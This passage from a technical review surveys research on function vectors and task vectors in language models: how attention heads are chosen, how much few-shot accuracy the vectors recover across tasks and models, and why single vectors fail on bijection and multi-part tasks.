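The insertion experiments show that the heads' outputs are often enough to produce the task. The removal experiments show that the model also depends on these heads when it has real demonstrations, so the function vector is not just an artificial way of getting the right answer. However, the comparison with induction heads slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads for their effect on answers in few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads for a pattern of attention on random text. Using separate tasks for the evaluation reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

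The earlier evidence for induction heads relied partly on how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a different measure from few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Induction heads can therefore help a model use a long text without contributing much to few-shot accuracy.

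The two kinds of head may also be related through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider the alternative that some heads do both jobs, but note that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot.

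Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to shuffled prompts and recovered most of the few-shot accuracy in nearly every model they tested, but not in Pythia 2.8B. They suggest that its heads may be too small, with only 80 dimensions each. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors recovered 84% of the gain in a model of the same family and size. The tasks and prompts differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the model's hidden state may contain the task while the sum of a few heads misses much of it.

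### Faster ways to choose the heads

Testing every head separately takes a lot of compute and might miss heads that matter only in combination. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) replaced this causal test with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses modified gradients to trace an answer back through the model and estimate how much each component contributed. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt, however many heads the model has.

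Their vectors come from instructed queries rather than demonstrations. In the instruction "Predict the country of the capital city", for example, the word "country" defines the task. A head scores highly if its attention from the last token to such words contributes to the right answer. For a head h, the score is:

score_h = the sum of max(R_hj, 0) over the positions j of the task-defining words

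R_hj is the relevance of the head's attention from the last position to position j. The researchers choose the task-defining words by hand, removing words from the instruction until removing any more would leave the task undefined.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B, inserting the vectors from 20 heads into queries without examples. Choosing heads by LRP instead of causal mediation raised average accuracy in every model, by up to 0.194. LRP was also about 500 times faster on average. On Llama-3.2-3B, it processed 1,542 samples a minute, while causal mediation processed fewer than five.

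LRP's accuracy gain over causal mediation depends on using the same heads for every task. When Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task, the two methods did about equally well. They suggest that LRP captures interactions between heads, which testing one head at a time would miss. But missing those interactions should also have hurt causal mediation when each task had its own heads. A simpler explanation may be that averaging causal effects over all tasks excludes heads that only a few tasks need. The tasks where only the shared heads chosen by LRP gave meaningful accuracy involved translation or capitalisation, which is consistent with this explanation.

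They also put each head's average output back at its original location instead of adding the sum at one layer. This distributed insertion raised accuracy in every comparison, by up to 0.156, and removed the need to search for the best layer. Todd and colleagues had found little overall benefit from a similar change in GPT-J. The newer experiments use instructions and instruction-tuned models, either of which could account for the difference. Because Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations rely on mostly different heads, vectors from demonstrations may not improve in the same way.

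Some of the remaining errors come from strict scoring. Pham and colleagues examined 41 wrong antonyms from their best method and judged that 26 were close to correct. Some were synonyms of the expected answer, such as "bad" instead of "evil", and others were prefixes that could begin a valid antonym. Counting all 26 as correct would raise accuracy to 0.96. That is generous, since the model might not finish a prefix such as "non" correctly, but it suggests that exact-match accuracy can understate how well a vector conveys a task.

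LRP and causal mediation select mostly different heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* finds even less overlap between heads with large causal effects and heads whose output stays similar when the prompt's format changes. The top heads by each measure (20 or fewer) have almost none in common, even though both kinds are in similar layers. A list of selected heads therefore depends partly on the method, and it doesn't necessarily show everywhere the model represents the task.

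A more recent method avoids testing the effect on the answer at all. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, first estimate how each head behaves on average across a large body of text. From the tokens in a prompt, they predict what the head would normally add to the hidden state. The difference between the actual and predicted output is the head's mean-field deviation:

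deviation = actual output − output predicted from the corpus averages

The prediction depends on which tokens are in the prompt but not on their order, so it would be the same for "hot:cold, big:small" and "hot:small, big:cold". Any information in the head's output about how the demonstrations pair inputs with outputs must therefore be in the deviation. Adler and colleagues tested how much the models rely on the deviation in few-shot prompts by replacing every head's output with the predicted output. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose on few-shot prompts by 9.90 in GPT-2 and 18.02 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. On ordinary text, it rose by 2.36 in both models.

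They then chose heads with large deviations and used the deviations for each task as the function vector. The accuracy was comparable to that of heads chosen by causal mediation, so the method's benefit is speed. After one pass over a corpus to estimate the averages, selecting the heads takes only one forward pass. However, a head with a large deviation does not always convey a task. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by their deviation on general text, five of the top twenty carried information about token positions.

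## How much accuracy simple tasks recover, and on which models

Averaged over many tasks, task vectors recover 80% to 90% of the accuracy gain from demonstrations, and function vectors recover 54% to 82%. But on one-step tasks with short answers, such as naming a capital or putting a verb into the past tense, the recovered share ranges from almost nothing to slightly more than the whole gain. Some of this variation depends on the kind of task, but much of it depends on the model. The recovered share for the same task can be high in one model and low in a larger one.

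### Task vectors by kind of task

The table gives LLaMA 13B's mean accuracies on the four task categories that Hendel and colleagues tested, and the share calculated from them. The last column gives the share for Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they tested.

| Category | Bare query | With task vector | Few-shot | Share, LLaMA 13B | Share, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.110 | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
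| Knowledge | 0.075 | 0.760 | 0.845 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Algorithmic | 0.200 | 0.820 | 0.893 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Translation | 0.185 | 0.695 | 0.815 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

In LLaMA 13B, the vector recovers nearly all of the few-shot accuracy on linguistic tasks and the smallest share on translation. But the differences between categories are small, and the test sets are probably small too. Nearly all the accuracies with vectors and with demonstrations are multiples of 0.02, which is what 50 queries per task would produce. The difference between 0.81 and 0.89 could be noise, but Pythia 2.8B's share of 0.59 on translation is too low for noise to explain.

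Recovery can vary more within a category of tasks than between categories. Among the algorithmic tasks in LLaMA 13B, the vector recovers 0.94 of the gain on converting a letter to upper case and slightly more than the whole gain on naming the next letter, but only 0.64 on naming the previous letter. Naming the previous letter is hard for the model even with demonstrations, perhaps because text rarely lists the alphabet backwards. Its accuracy on this task is 0.50 with demonstrations and 0.34 with the vector.

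The task vector can also recover little of the gain on tasks that the model does perfectly with demonstrations. With demonstrations, GPT-J always converts capitals to lower case correctly, but its accuracy with the task vector is 0.46, compared with 0.94 for the opposite conversion. Model size doesn't explain such cases either. When the task is to give the last item of a list, the vector recovers 0.98 of the gain in Pythia 2.8B, 0.58 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.98 in Pythia 12B, although all three models have few-shot accuracies of at least 0.98.

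The pattern is clearer for translation. The next table lists translation from English into French or Spanish separately from translation from those languages into English. The three accuracies are for translation from English.

| Model | Bare query | With task vector | Few-shot | Share, from English | Share, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
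| Pythia 6.9B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Pythia 2.8B's low score on translation comes almost entirely from translating out of English. From English to French, for example, the vector raises its accuracy from 0.16 to 0.28, while demonstrations raise it to 0.60, so the vector recovers 27% of the gain from demonstrations.

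With demonstrations, the smallest Pythia model translates from English at least as well as the two larger ones, so its lower recovered share isn't due to knowing less French or Spanish. A single vector brings out more of this ability as the models get larger, and the recovered share more than doubles while the ability itself stays about the same. A low recovered share is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. LLaMA 13B instead does worse when translating into English, so translating from English is not always harder.

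### Function vectors by task

The per-task results for function vectors vary more. Todd and colleagues report these accuracies for GPT-J on bare queries:

| Task | Accuracy with function vector |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% |
| Present to past | 19.7% |

The test includes only queries that GPT-J gets right with ten demonstrations, so these accuracies are close to the share of few-shot accuracy recovered. They are rough, since they average 52.2%, while the main results for the same six tasks average 57.5%.

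On the past tense, where the sum of ten heads scores low, Hendel and colleagues' task vector gives GPT-J 0.76 accuracy, about 79% of the 0.96 the model reaches with demonstrations. The test words and prompt formats differ, but the gap between the two methods is large enough to suggest that the sum misses something that the whole hidden state contains.

The prompt format may also be part of the problem. Todd and colleagues also added the function vector to ordinary sentences. When the prompt was 'The word "x", means', with a verb in place of x, GPT-J produced the correct past tense 49.3% of the time, and with another sentence it did so 67.2% of the time. For plurals, accuracy was 82.9% with the first sentence, compared with 47.0% on bare queries. The scoring was more lenient for sentences, because the correct word could appear anywhere in the next five tokens. The researchers also added the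 vector again at each of those tokens. Even with the lenient scoring, GPT-J almost never produced the correct words without the vector.

These six tasks are also easier than most of the others. On 34 additional tasks, accuracy with the function vector averages 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B, about ten points lower than on the original six in both models. Todd and colleagues did not test vectors for tasks on which the model does badly with demonstrations, so even these averages exclude those tasks.

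The function vector had little effect at any layer of GPT-J on four tasks: giving a synonym, judging whether a film review is positive or negative, naming an athlete's sport, and converting a word's first letter to lower case. Strict scoring may explain the failure on synonyms, since many words have several synonyms and the dataset accepts only one. It's a less plausible explanation for the other three tasks, which usually have one clear answer.

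GPT-J's task vector was also much worse at converting letters to lower case than to upper case. Todd and colleagues' prompts put the answer after "A:", where most text starts with a capital, so the format may make converting to lower case harder. But Hendel and colleagues used an arrow, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### When the answer is in the prompt

In an extractive task, the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to select it. Todd and colleagues tested tasks such as choosing the first or last word in a list, finding the one animal in a list of objects, and extracting a person's name from a sentence in a news article.

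Across 22 tasks, most of them extractive, GPT-J chose the right word much more often with a function vector than on bare queries. The choice of layer mattered less than for tasks like antonyms, although many tasks still did best in the middle layers. This suggests that function vectors can convey a rule for selecting a word as well as a relation between words.

These tasks need a different accuracy baseline, because a model that picks randomly from three words will be right a third of the time. Demonstrations don't always raise accuracy above chance. Even with them, GPT-J could not reliably choose the alphabetically first word, so Todd and colleagues did not analyse that task further.

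### Precise answers and changes of style

All these tasks have short answers that a program can check. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) also tested function vectors on two tasks that change the style or content of a whole sentence: making a toxic sentence polite and making a negative review positive. They mainly used Llama 2-Chat 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained for conversation.

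Function vectors worked well on tasks with precise answers. For example, they raised accuracy at capitalising words from 28.8% to 97.1%. The vector made results worse on reviews, where the share of outputs that a classifier judged positive fell from 23.8% to 15.4%. For toxic sentences, tested on the original Llama 2 7B, the share of outputs that a classifier considered safe fell from 67.2% to 40.5%, but the standard deviation was 33 points, so this fall may not be a real effect.

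Vectors built from a model's activations can change the tone of a review. Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which come from differences in activations between contrasting examples. They added the in-context vectors at every layer. The in-context vectors produced positive outputs 86.5% of the time, but the text was also much more repetitive. Function vectors did better on the precise tasks.

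Brumley and colleagues suggest that function vectors work when a few attention heads have a large effect on the task. The combined causal effect of the top 20 heads was high for capitals and low for detoxification, and it correlated strongly with the function vector's accuracy. This is limited evidence, because they had only six tasks and a head's causal effect measures nearly the same thing as the function vector's accuracy. In detoxification, a polite rewrite can also begin in many ways, so a measure based on one correct answer may underestimate the heads' contribution.

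### Results from up to 36 models

One of the original papers tested seven models and the other tested five, mostly from a few families. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Its 11 tasks were antonyms, the past tense, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian.

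They tried both kinds of vector at every layer. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and scaled the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the best vector reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five demonstrations.

| Method | At least 50% of few-shot accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
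|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

In nearly a third of pairs, the best task vector reached less than half of the few-shot accuracy. These figures somewhat overstate the recovery, because Da Silva and colleagues divide by few-shot accuracy without first subtracting zero-shot accuracy.

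The contrast with Hendel and colleagues' averages is partly due to the choice of tasks. Eight of the replication's 11 tasks are translation, and four of these translate from English, the weak direction in Pythia. Hendel and colleagues' own Pythia 2.8B results look similar on the seven of their tasks that overlap with the newer set. The vector reaches half of few-shot accuracy on five of these tasks and 90% on two. LLaMA 13B does much better, reaching at least 75% on all seven and 90% on four. The replication therefore shows that the earlier averages depended on favourable tasks and models, more than it contradicts the earlier measurements.

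It's hard to say which kind of vector is better. Function vectors score higher after a full search, but task vectors score higher when function vectors use the default settings. The full search tries 64 combinations of head count and strength at each layer, while task vectors have only the layer to tune. With 50 test pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, chance would typically move a score by 6 or 7 points, so taking the best of hundreds of scores gives function vectors an advantage.

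### Differences between models

Task vectors work more reliably in large models, and gave decent results in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights that Da Silva and colleagues tested. Function vectors show almost no such pattern, apart from poor results in many models when translating from English. Google's Gemma 2 models gave mixed results, and the 27-billion-weight version did especially badly.

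Some of Todd and colleagues' results improve sharply with model size. In Llama 2 13B, the function vector for putting the last verb in a list into the past tense gives 0.22 accuracy, compared with 0.96 with demonstrations. In Llama 2 70B, the vector gives 0.93. But the vector's accuracy at translating the last word into French falls from 0.32 in the 13B model to 0.13 in the 70B model, even though the larger model does better with demonstrations.

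The number of heads needed for a function vector also differs greatly. On capitals, GPT-J gets close to its best accuracy with 2 of its 448 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector has little effect until it includes 128 heads, and accuracy keeps improving up to 512, half of the total. The idea that a few heads carry the task fits GPT-J well but doesn't fit Mistral on capitals. Across models, translation from English usually needs more heads than the other tasks.

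Function vectors work better on average in models with post-training, such as instruction tuning, especially when the vectors are built from many attention heads, while task vectors work worse in these models. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may spread access to information across more heads. This could explain the results for function vectors, but it's less clear why it would make task vectors, which are whole hidden states, less useful.

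They looked for other causes but found no convincing one. Differences in the number of layers, number of heads, vocabulary size and type of attention did not match the pattern of failures. One possible exception was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to imitate a larger model and behaves unusually in its early layers. They speculate that the amount, quality and style of training data matter, but couldn't train models to test this.

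In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied vectors that change a model's behaviour, such as the opinions it expresses. These vectors were more reliable when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions. If the same is true of function vectors, a task may fail in a model because the model represents the task's examples inconsistently. This explanation is a guess, because Braun studied one model and a different method.

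There is less evidence about newer models. Da Silva and colleagues tested families as recent as Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues' translation results for Qwen3-8B imply a share of 0.71, which is within the range for older models. Closed models are harder to study because extracting and inserting vectors requires access to their activations.

### What the scores leave out

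The choice of layer affects every comparison between these studies. Todd and colleagues use a fixed layer, which lowers the score for any task that works better at another layer. Da Silva and colleagues report the best result over all layers. This shows what is possible, but it is higher than a user could expect after choosing a layer in advance, as Hendel and colleagues did.

The choice of layer matters most for task vectors. In many of the newer tests, accuracy is high at the best layer but low on average across layers. Finding a good layer takes additional queries with known answers, so the method uses more labelled examples than the demonstrations in the prompt. The best layer may also depend on the kind of task. Brumley and colleagues found that moving the function vector to the middle layer reduced performance on the precise tasks but improved average performance on the two style tasks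 by about 10%.

Scoring by the first token can also be too strict, because a wrong first choice counts as a complete failure even if the function vector made a valid answer much more likely. For the English word "advertisement", the French dataset expects "publicité", but the vector also makes GPT-J much more likely to begin "annonce", another valid translation. For "wolf", GPT-J gives the wrong answer, although the vector greatly increases the probability of a token that begins "loup", the correct translation.

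The focus on single tokens also favours common words, because tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole and split rare ones into pieces. Hendel and colleagues' requirement of single-token answers therefore excludes many rarer names and translations. Todd and colleagues similarly required both words in each antonym pair to be single tokens. The high shares of few-shot accuracy recovered on these tasks mostly measure how well vectors elicit common words, and may not hold for rarer ones.

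## Tasks that a single vector does not carry

Most of the tasks discussed so far apply one familiar relation to every query and have answers of a word or two. One demonstration is often enough to identify such a task. A single vector does much worse when the model has to learn a new rule from the demonstrations, when the right operation depends on the query, or when the answer has several parts.

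### Sorting strings by length

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*), compared two tasks in LLaMA 7B, naming capitals and categorising strings by length. In the categorisation task, the input is a string of one to ten random letters, and the answer is 0 if there are fewer than six letters and 1 otherwise. A prompt might be "wkc → 0, tbrmoqae → 1, niaps →", where the correct answer is 0.

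No single demonstration can define this rule. "wkc → 0" fits a cut-off at four characters as well as one at six, and it also fits rules about which letters the string contains. Each further demonstration excludes some of these possibilities, so the model's accuracy on the string task passes 80% only with more than seven demonstrations. Sorting strings by an arbitrary cut-off is closer to task learning. Naming capitals is a case of task recognition, and one demonstration raises accuracy on it from 0 to 70%, while more demonstrations add little.

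Zheng and colleagues first tried an ordinary task vector, copying the hidden state at the final arrow from a run with real demonstrations into a run without informative ones. On the capitals task, a vector from a prompt with at least three demonstrations gave about the same accuracy as the demonstrations themselves. On the string task, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance level.

They then looked for the missing information elsewhere in the prompt. For each pair of positions, they multiplied the attention between them by the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough measure of how much that link contributes to the answer. In the middle layers, the strongest links ran from the labels in the demonstrations (the 0s and 1s) to the final arrow. This suggested a second experiment:

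1. The model processes a prompt with real demonstrations, and the experimenter records the hidden state at every label after a middle layer.
2. The model processes another prompt with the same number of demonstrations, but with different strings and random labels.
3. The experimenter overwrites the hidden state at each label in the second prompt with the corresponding state from the first. The final arrow is left alone, so it can get the rule only by attending to the labels.

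Zheng and colleagues call the copied states rule vectors, or local task vectors in the paper's later title. The next table compares them with two versions of the ordinary task vector, one from a single prompt and one averaged over many prompts. Chance is 0.50 on every task.

| Rule for answering 1 | Real demonstrations | One vector, single prompt | One vector, averaged | A vector at every label |
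|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 characters, only "a" and "b" | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| More than 5 characters, any letters | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| y ≥ x for a pair (x, y), 8 demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| y ≥ x for a pair (x, y), 16 demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The vectors at the labels recover more of the accuracy gained from demonstrations than a single vector does, but not all of it. On the simplest strings, real demonstrations raise accuracy 0.28 above chance. The label vectors raise it by 0.16, or 57% as much, and the vector from a single prompt raises it by 0.07, or 25% as much. Across the five rows, the label vectors recover between 43% and 71% of the gain.

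The averaged vector complicates the conclusion that these tasks have no task vector. It beats the single-prompt vector in every row, and for digits it also beats the label vectors. Some information about the rule must therefore reach the final arrow, though it may be too weak for one prompt's hidden state to convey.

It's also unclear what the label states contain. The labels alone don't determine the rule, so each state must also include something about the string before it. The later layers may compare the query with each stored demonstration, like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which would explain why a single vector does so badly.

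Zheng and colleagues tested a version of this idea by removing the directions in the label states that encode the length of the string. This reduced accuracy in the early layers but had little effect in the middle layers, where copying the states works best. They conclude that the states in the middle layers encode an abstract version of the rule. However, their method removes only linearly encoded information, so the states could still encode the length in another form.

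Copying the label states also improves accuracy on capitals, but it works best at an earlier layer than copying the state at the final arrow. Task information therefore seems to collect at the labels and then converge on the arrow. In the string task, that convergence is weak or missing. These results come from one early model and a handful of two-way categorisation tasks, so they don't show how often other models behave this way.

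### A task vector as one blended demonstration

Dong and colleagues argue that a single vector should fail even on some mappings the model knows well, because the vector works like one demonstration blended from all the demonstrations in the prompt.

The argument starts with a simplified transformer that uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. The inputs and outputs are vectors instead of words. In each prompt, the outputs follow y_i = Wx_i for a new random matrix W, so the model has to estimate W from the demonstrations and apply it to the query x.

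Earlier theoretical work had found the best way for a single layer to do this when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Apart from a constant factor, its prediction is:

y_1(x_1 · x) + y_2(x_2 · x) + … + y_n(x_n · x)

The layer compares the query with each demonstration's input and weights that demonstration's output by the similarity. This is the same as multiplying x by an estimated matrix:

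W' = y_1x_1ᵀ + y_2x_2ᵀ + … + y_nx_nᵀ

Each term has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of one vector (y_1 for the first term). The sum of several terms can have a higher rank and send different inputs in different directions.

Dong and colleagues add an empty token between each input and output, in the place of the arrow. Their analysis of training shows how the arrow position can come to hold a weighted sum of the demonstrations:

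x_tv = β_1x_1 + … + β_nx_n and y_tv = β_1y_1 + … + β_ny_n

Inserting this state into a prompt that contains only a query makes the prompt equivalent to one with a single demonstration, x_tv → y_tv. The estimated matrix is then y_tvx_tvᵀ, which has rank one. Every demonstration contributes to this matrix, but the sum does not preserve which input went with which output.

For example, suppose the task is to swap two numbers, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). If the model uses them separately, W' is the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and the model answers every query correctly. Blending them with equal weights gives the single demonstration (1, 1) → (1, 1). Its rank-one matrix turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1), which is equally close to the two possible answers.

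The linear combination conjecture is that task vectors in real language models work the same way. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Dong and colleagues call it the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture and describe the vector as a demonstration "distilled" from the originals. This wording is weaker because distilling could involve more than taking a weighted sum.

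### Why a rank-one matrix cannot undo its own mapping

Dong and colleagues test the conjecture with bijection tasks, which mix a mapping with its inverse. For example, the answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". Each input has only one right answer, but the model must convert lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase.

Suppose that a matrix W has to turn x into y and also turn y back into x, where neither vector is zero. If W has rank one, it can be written as uvᵀ for some vectors u and v. Then:

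y = Wx = (v · x)u

x = Wy = (v · y)u

The brackets contain ordinary numbers, so x and y are both multiples of u. Therefore y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives Wy = cWx, or x = cy. Substituting y = cx gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1, and y is x or −x.

The rank-one matrix xxᵀ/(x · x) leaves x unchanged, and its negative maps x to −x. A rank-one matrix can exchange x only with itself or with −x.

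### Results on mixed mappings

Dong and colleagues tested Llama 7B with ten demonstrations on each mapping, its inverse and the mixture of the two. Each pair of figures in the second and third columns gives the result for the mapping first, then for its inverse.

| Mapping | Few-shot, each direction | Task vector, each direction | Few-shot, mixture | Task vector, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
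| English to French | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present to gerund | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present to past perfect | 0.82, 0.94 | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.78, 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

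The clearest example is converting letters between upper and lower case. With demonstrations, the model gets every query right, whether the prompt contains one direction or both. The task vector works well for either direction alone, but its accuracy falls to 0.55 when the two are mixed. Dong and colleagues report that the model still finds the correct letter but fails to distinguish between upper and lower case.

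The averages across the eight mappings follow the same pattern, with the vector's mean accuracy falling from 0.85 on single directions to 0.42 on mixtures, about half. A model would get this result if it chose the direction at random and then performed it as well as usual, or if it always applied the same direction and half the queries needed the other one.

But the mixtures are also harder with real demonstrations, where mean accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.69. For present and past tense, it falls to 0.52, barely above the 0.49 that the model would get by choosing a direction at random. The vector scores 0.33, but this task is a weak test of the limits of vectors because the demonstrations don't work either. Letter case and gerunds are better tests, since the model can do most of the mixture with demonstrations.

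Copying letters and finding antonyms are exceptions. The vector scores 0.98 on copying, compared with 1.00 for demonstrations. On antonyms, which already run in both directions, it scores 0.73, compared with 0.83. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two cases that the proof allows, y = x for copying and y = −x for antonyms.

### Does the rank of the matrix explain the failures?

Some evidence suggests that real models combine demonstrations as the conjecture describes. Dong and colleagues found that the final arrow draws on the outputs of all the demonstrations just before the layer where inserting the vector works best. When they changed one demonstration at a time, changing a later one affected the vector more than changing an earlier one, as their theory predicts. However, these patterns would also fit many other accounts in which the arrow collects information from the demonstrations.

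If the rank-one limit applied literally to language models, it would also rule out tasks on which a single vector succeeds. In the linear model, every output is a multiple of one vector u. If the model picked the token that best matched the output, it could give at most two answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Yet converting the alphabet to upper case requires 26 answers, and the vector scores 0.91 on that task. The later layers of a real model must therefore do more than multiply the query by a rank-one matrix. Todd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they showed that function vectors for antonyms can't be simple offsets. Because the later layers can do more, the proof doesn't rule out success on the mixture in a real model.

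The explanation for antonyms is doubtful too. It would require "happy" and "sad" to have nearly opposite vectors. But antonyms tend to occur in similar contexts ("I feel happy", "I feel sad"), so word embeddings usually give them similar vectors.

A more direct test is to compare the vector with one actual demonstration. In linear transformers, Dong and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. Their results for Llama 13B are less consistent:

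| Kind of task | One demonstration | Task vector, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Algorithmic | 73.7% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| Linguistic | 56.2% | 85.2% |
| Bijection | 44.8% | 50.7% |

The vector matches one demonstration on knowledge tasks but is 29 points better on linguistic tasks, so treating it as a single demonstration doesn't reliably predict its accuracy. The conjecture could still be true, because a blend of ten demonstrations might be clearer than any one of them. Inserting several vectors instead of one into prompts with demonstrations improves accuracy on mixtures by only one or two points, which is weak support for the idea that the number of vectors is the main obstacle.

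The dummy query could explain the failures on mixtures more simply than the rank-one limit does. If the dummy query is "D →", the hidden state at the arrow may already specify a lower-case answer. Inserting that state after "k →" would then give the wrong case, as would happen for about half of all test queries. Splitting the results by the case of the dummy query would help to separate the two explanations.

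### Answers with several parts

The letter-case failures involve a single token. Longer answers create a different problem, because the experimenter inserts the vector once but the model has to generate many tokens.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks, far more than the few dozen in earlier work. They started with Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers, and used a language model to remove unsuitable tasks, such as "What is the largest city on this continent?", which has too few possible inputs. Language models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each remaining task. One task is to rewrite a sentence using hyperbole, so "The house was very old" might become "The house was older than the hills".

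For each task, Tikhonov and colleagues ran ten tests on Llama-3 8B, each with a task vector from seven demonstrations. Since many tasks have no single correct answer, another language model gave each output separate scores from 0 to 10 for format and correctness.

The vectors worked best at layer 15, but even there the average mark for correctness was below 3 out of 10. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that task vectors work well on only a small subset of the tasks. This result is much worse than the 80–90% recovery on Hendel and colleagues' tasks, although marks from a language model aren't directly comparable with accuracy.

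The tasks were grouped by the first verb of the instruction. For "convert", "classify" and "analyze", correctness rose markedly around layer 15. For "edit" and "describe", it was roughly the same at every layer. But the verb is a crude guide to what a task requires. For example, "analyze" includes tasks that need a one-word label and tasks that need a label for every word in a sentence.

The examples of success and failure are more informative:

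| Task and input | Output with task vector | Output with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a topic: "World Cup football results" | Sports | Sports |
| Make imperative: "It's crucial to save water." | Save water. | Save water. |
| Categorise items: "Banana, Pen, Shark" | The three items again, in several orders | A category for each item, such as "Banana: Fruit" |
| Label parts of speech: "We love to travel in the summer." | The sentence again, without labels | Each word followed by its part of speech |

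The vector also worked when the task was to translate a sentence about a novel into French, so length alone doesn't explain these failures. Once the output starts in French, the model can follow the text already written, and the vector may only need to influence the first few words. In the tasks that fail, the model has to do something new for each item and keep to an unusual format. The model is right to repeat "Banana" first, but nothing in the text so far indicates that a colon and a category should come next.

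Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may have identified the task as choosing from a set of classes without identifying what each class was. The scoring may exaggerate this difference, since the judge's instructions call for a high format mark for any classification label, even a wrong one.

The researchers built a task with a fixed structure to see where the missing information might be. The input describes a car, and the output is a record in JSON, a text format that pairs keys with values. For a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan in Sydney, the correct output is {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. The researchers recorded hidden states throughout the output of the last demonstration and inserted each one while the model generated the new record.

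Different states helped the model produce different parts of the answer. For example, the state at the colon before "green" in the demonstration made the model produce "red", the right colour for the new car. This state seems to encode an instruction to give the car's colour, since copying would have produced "green". The first useful state was at the opening bracket and quotation mark, not at the arrow, where researchers normally extract the task vector.

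Tikhonov and colleagues repeated the test with 100 descriptions. They compared an ordinary task vector, inserted once at the arrow, with subtask vectors inserted at the corresponding points in the output. The table gives the average probability of the correct token.

| Token to predict | No vector | One task vector | Subtask vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
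| The key "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The key "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

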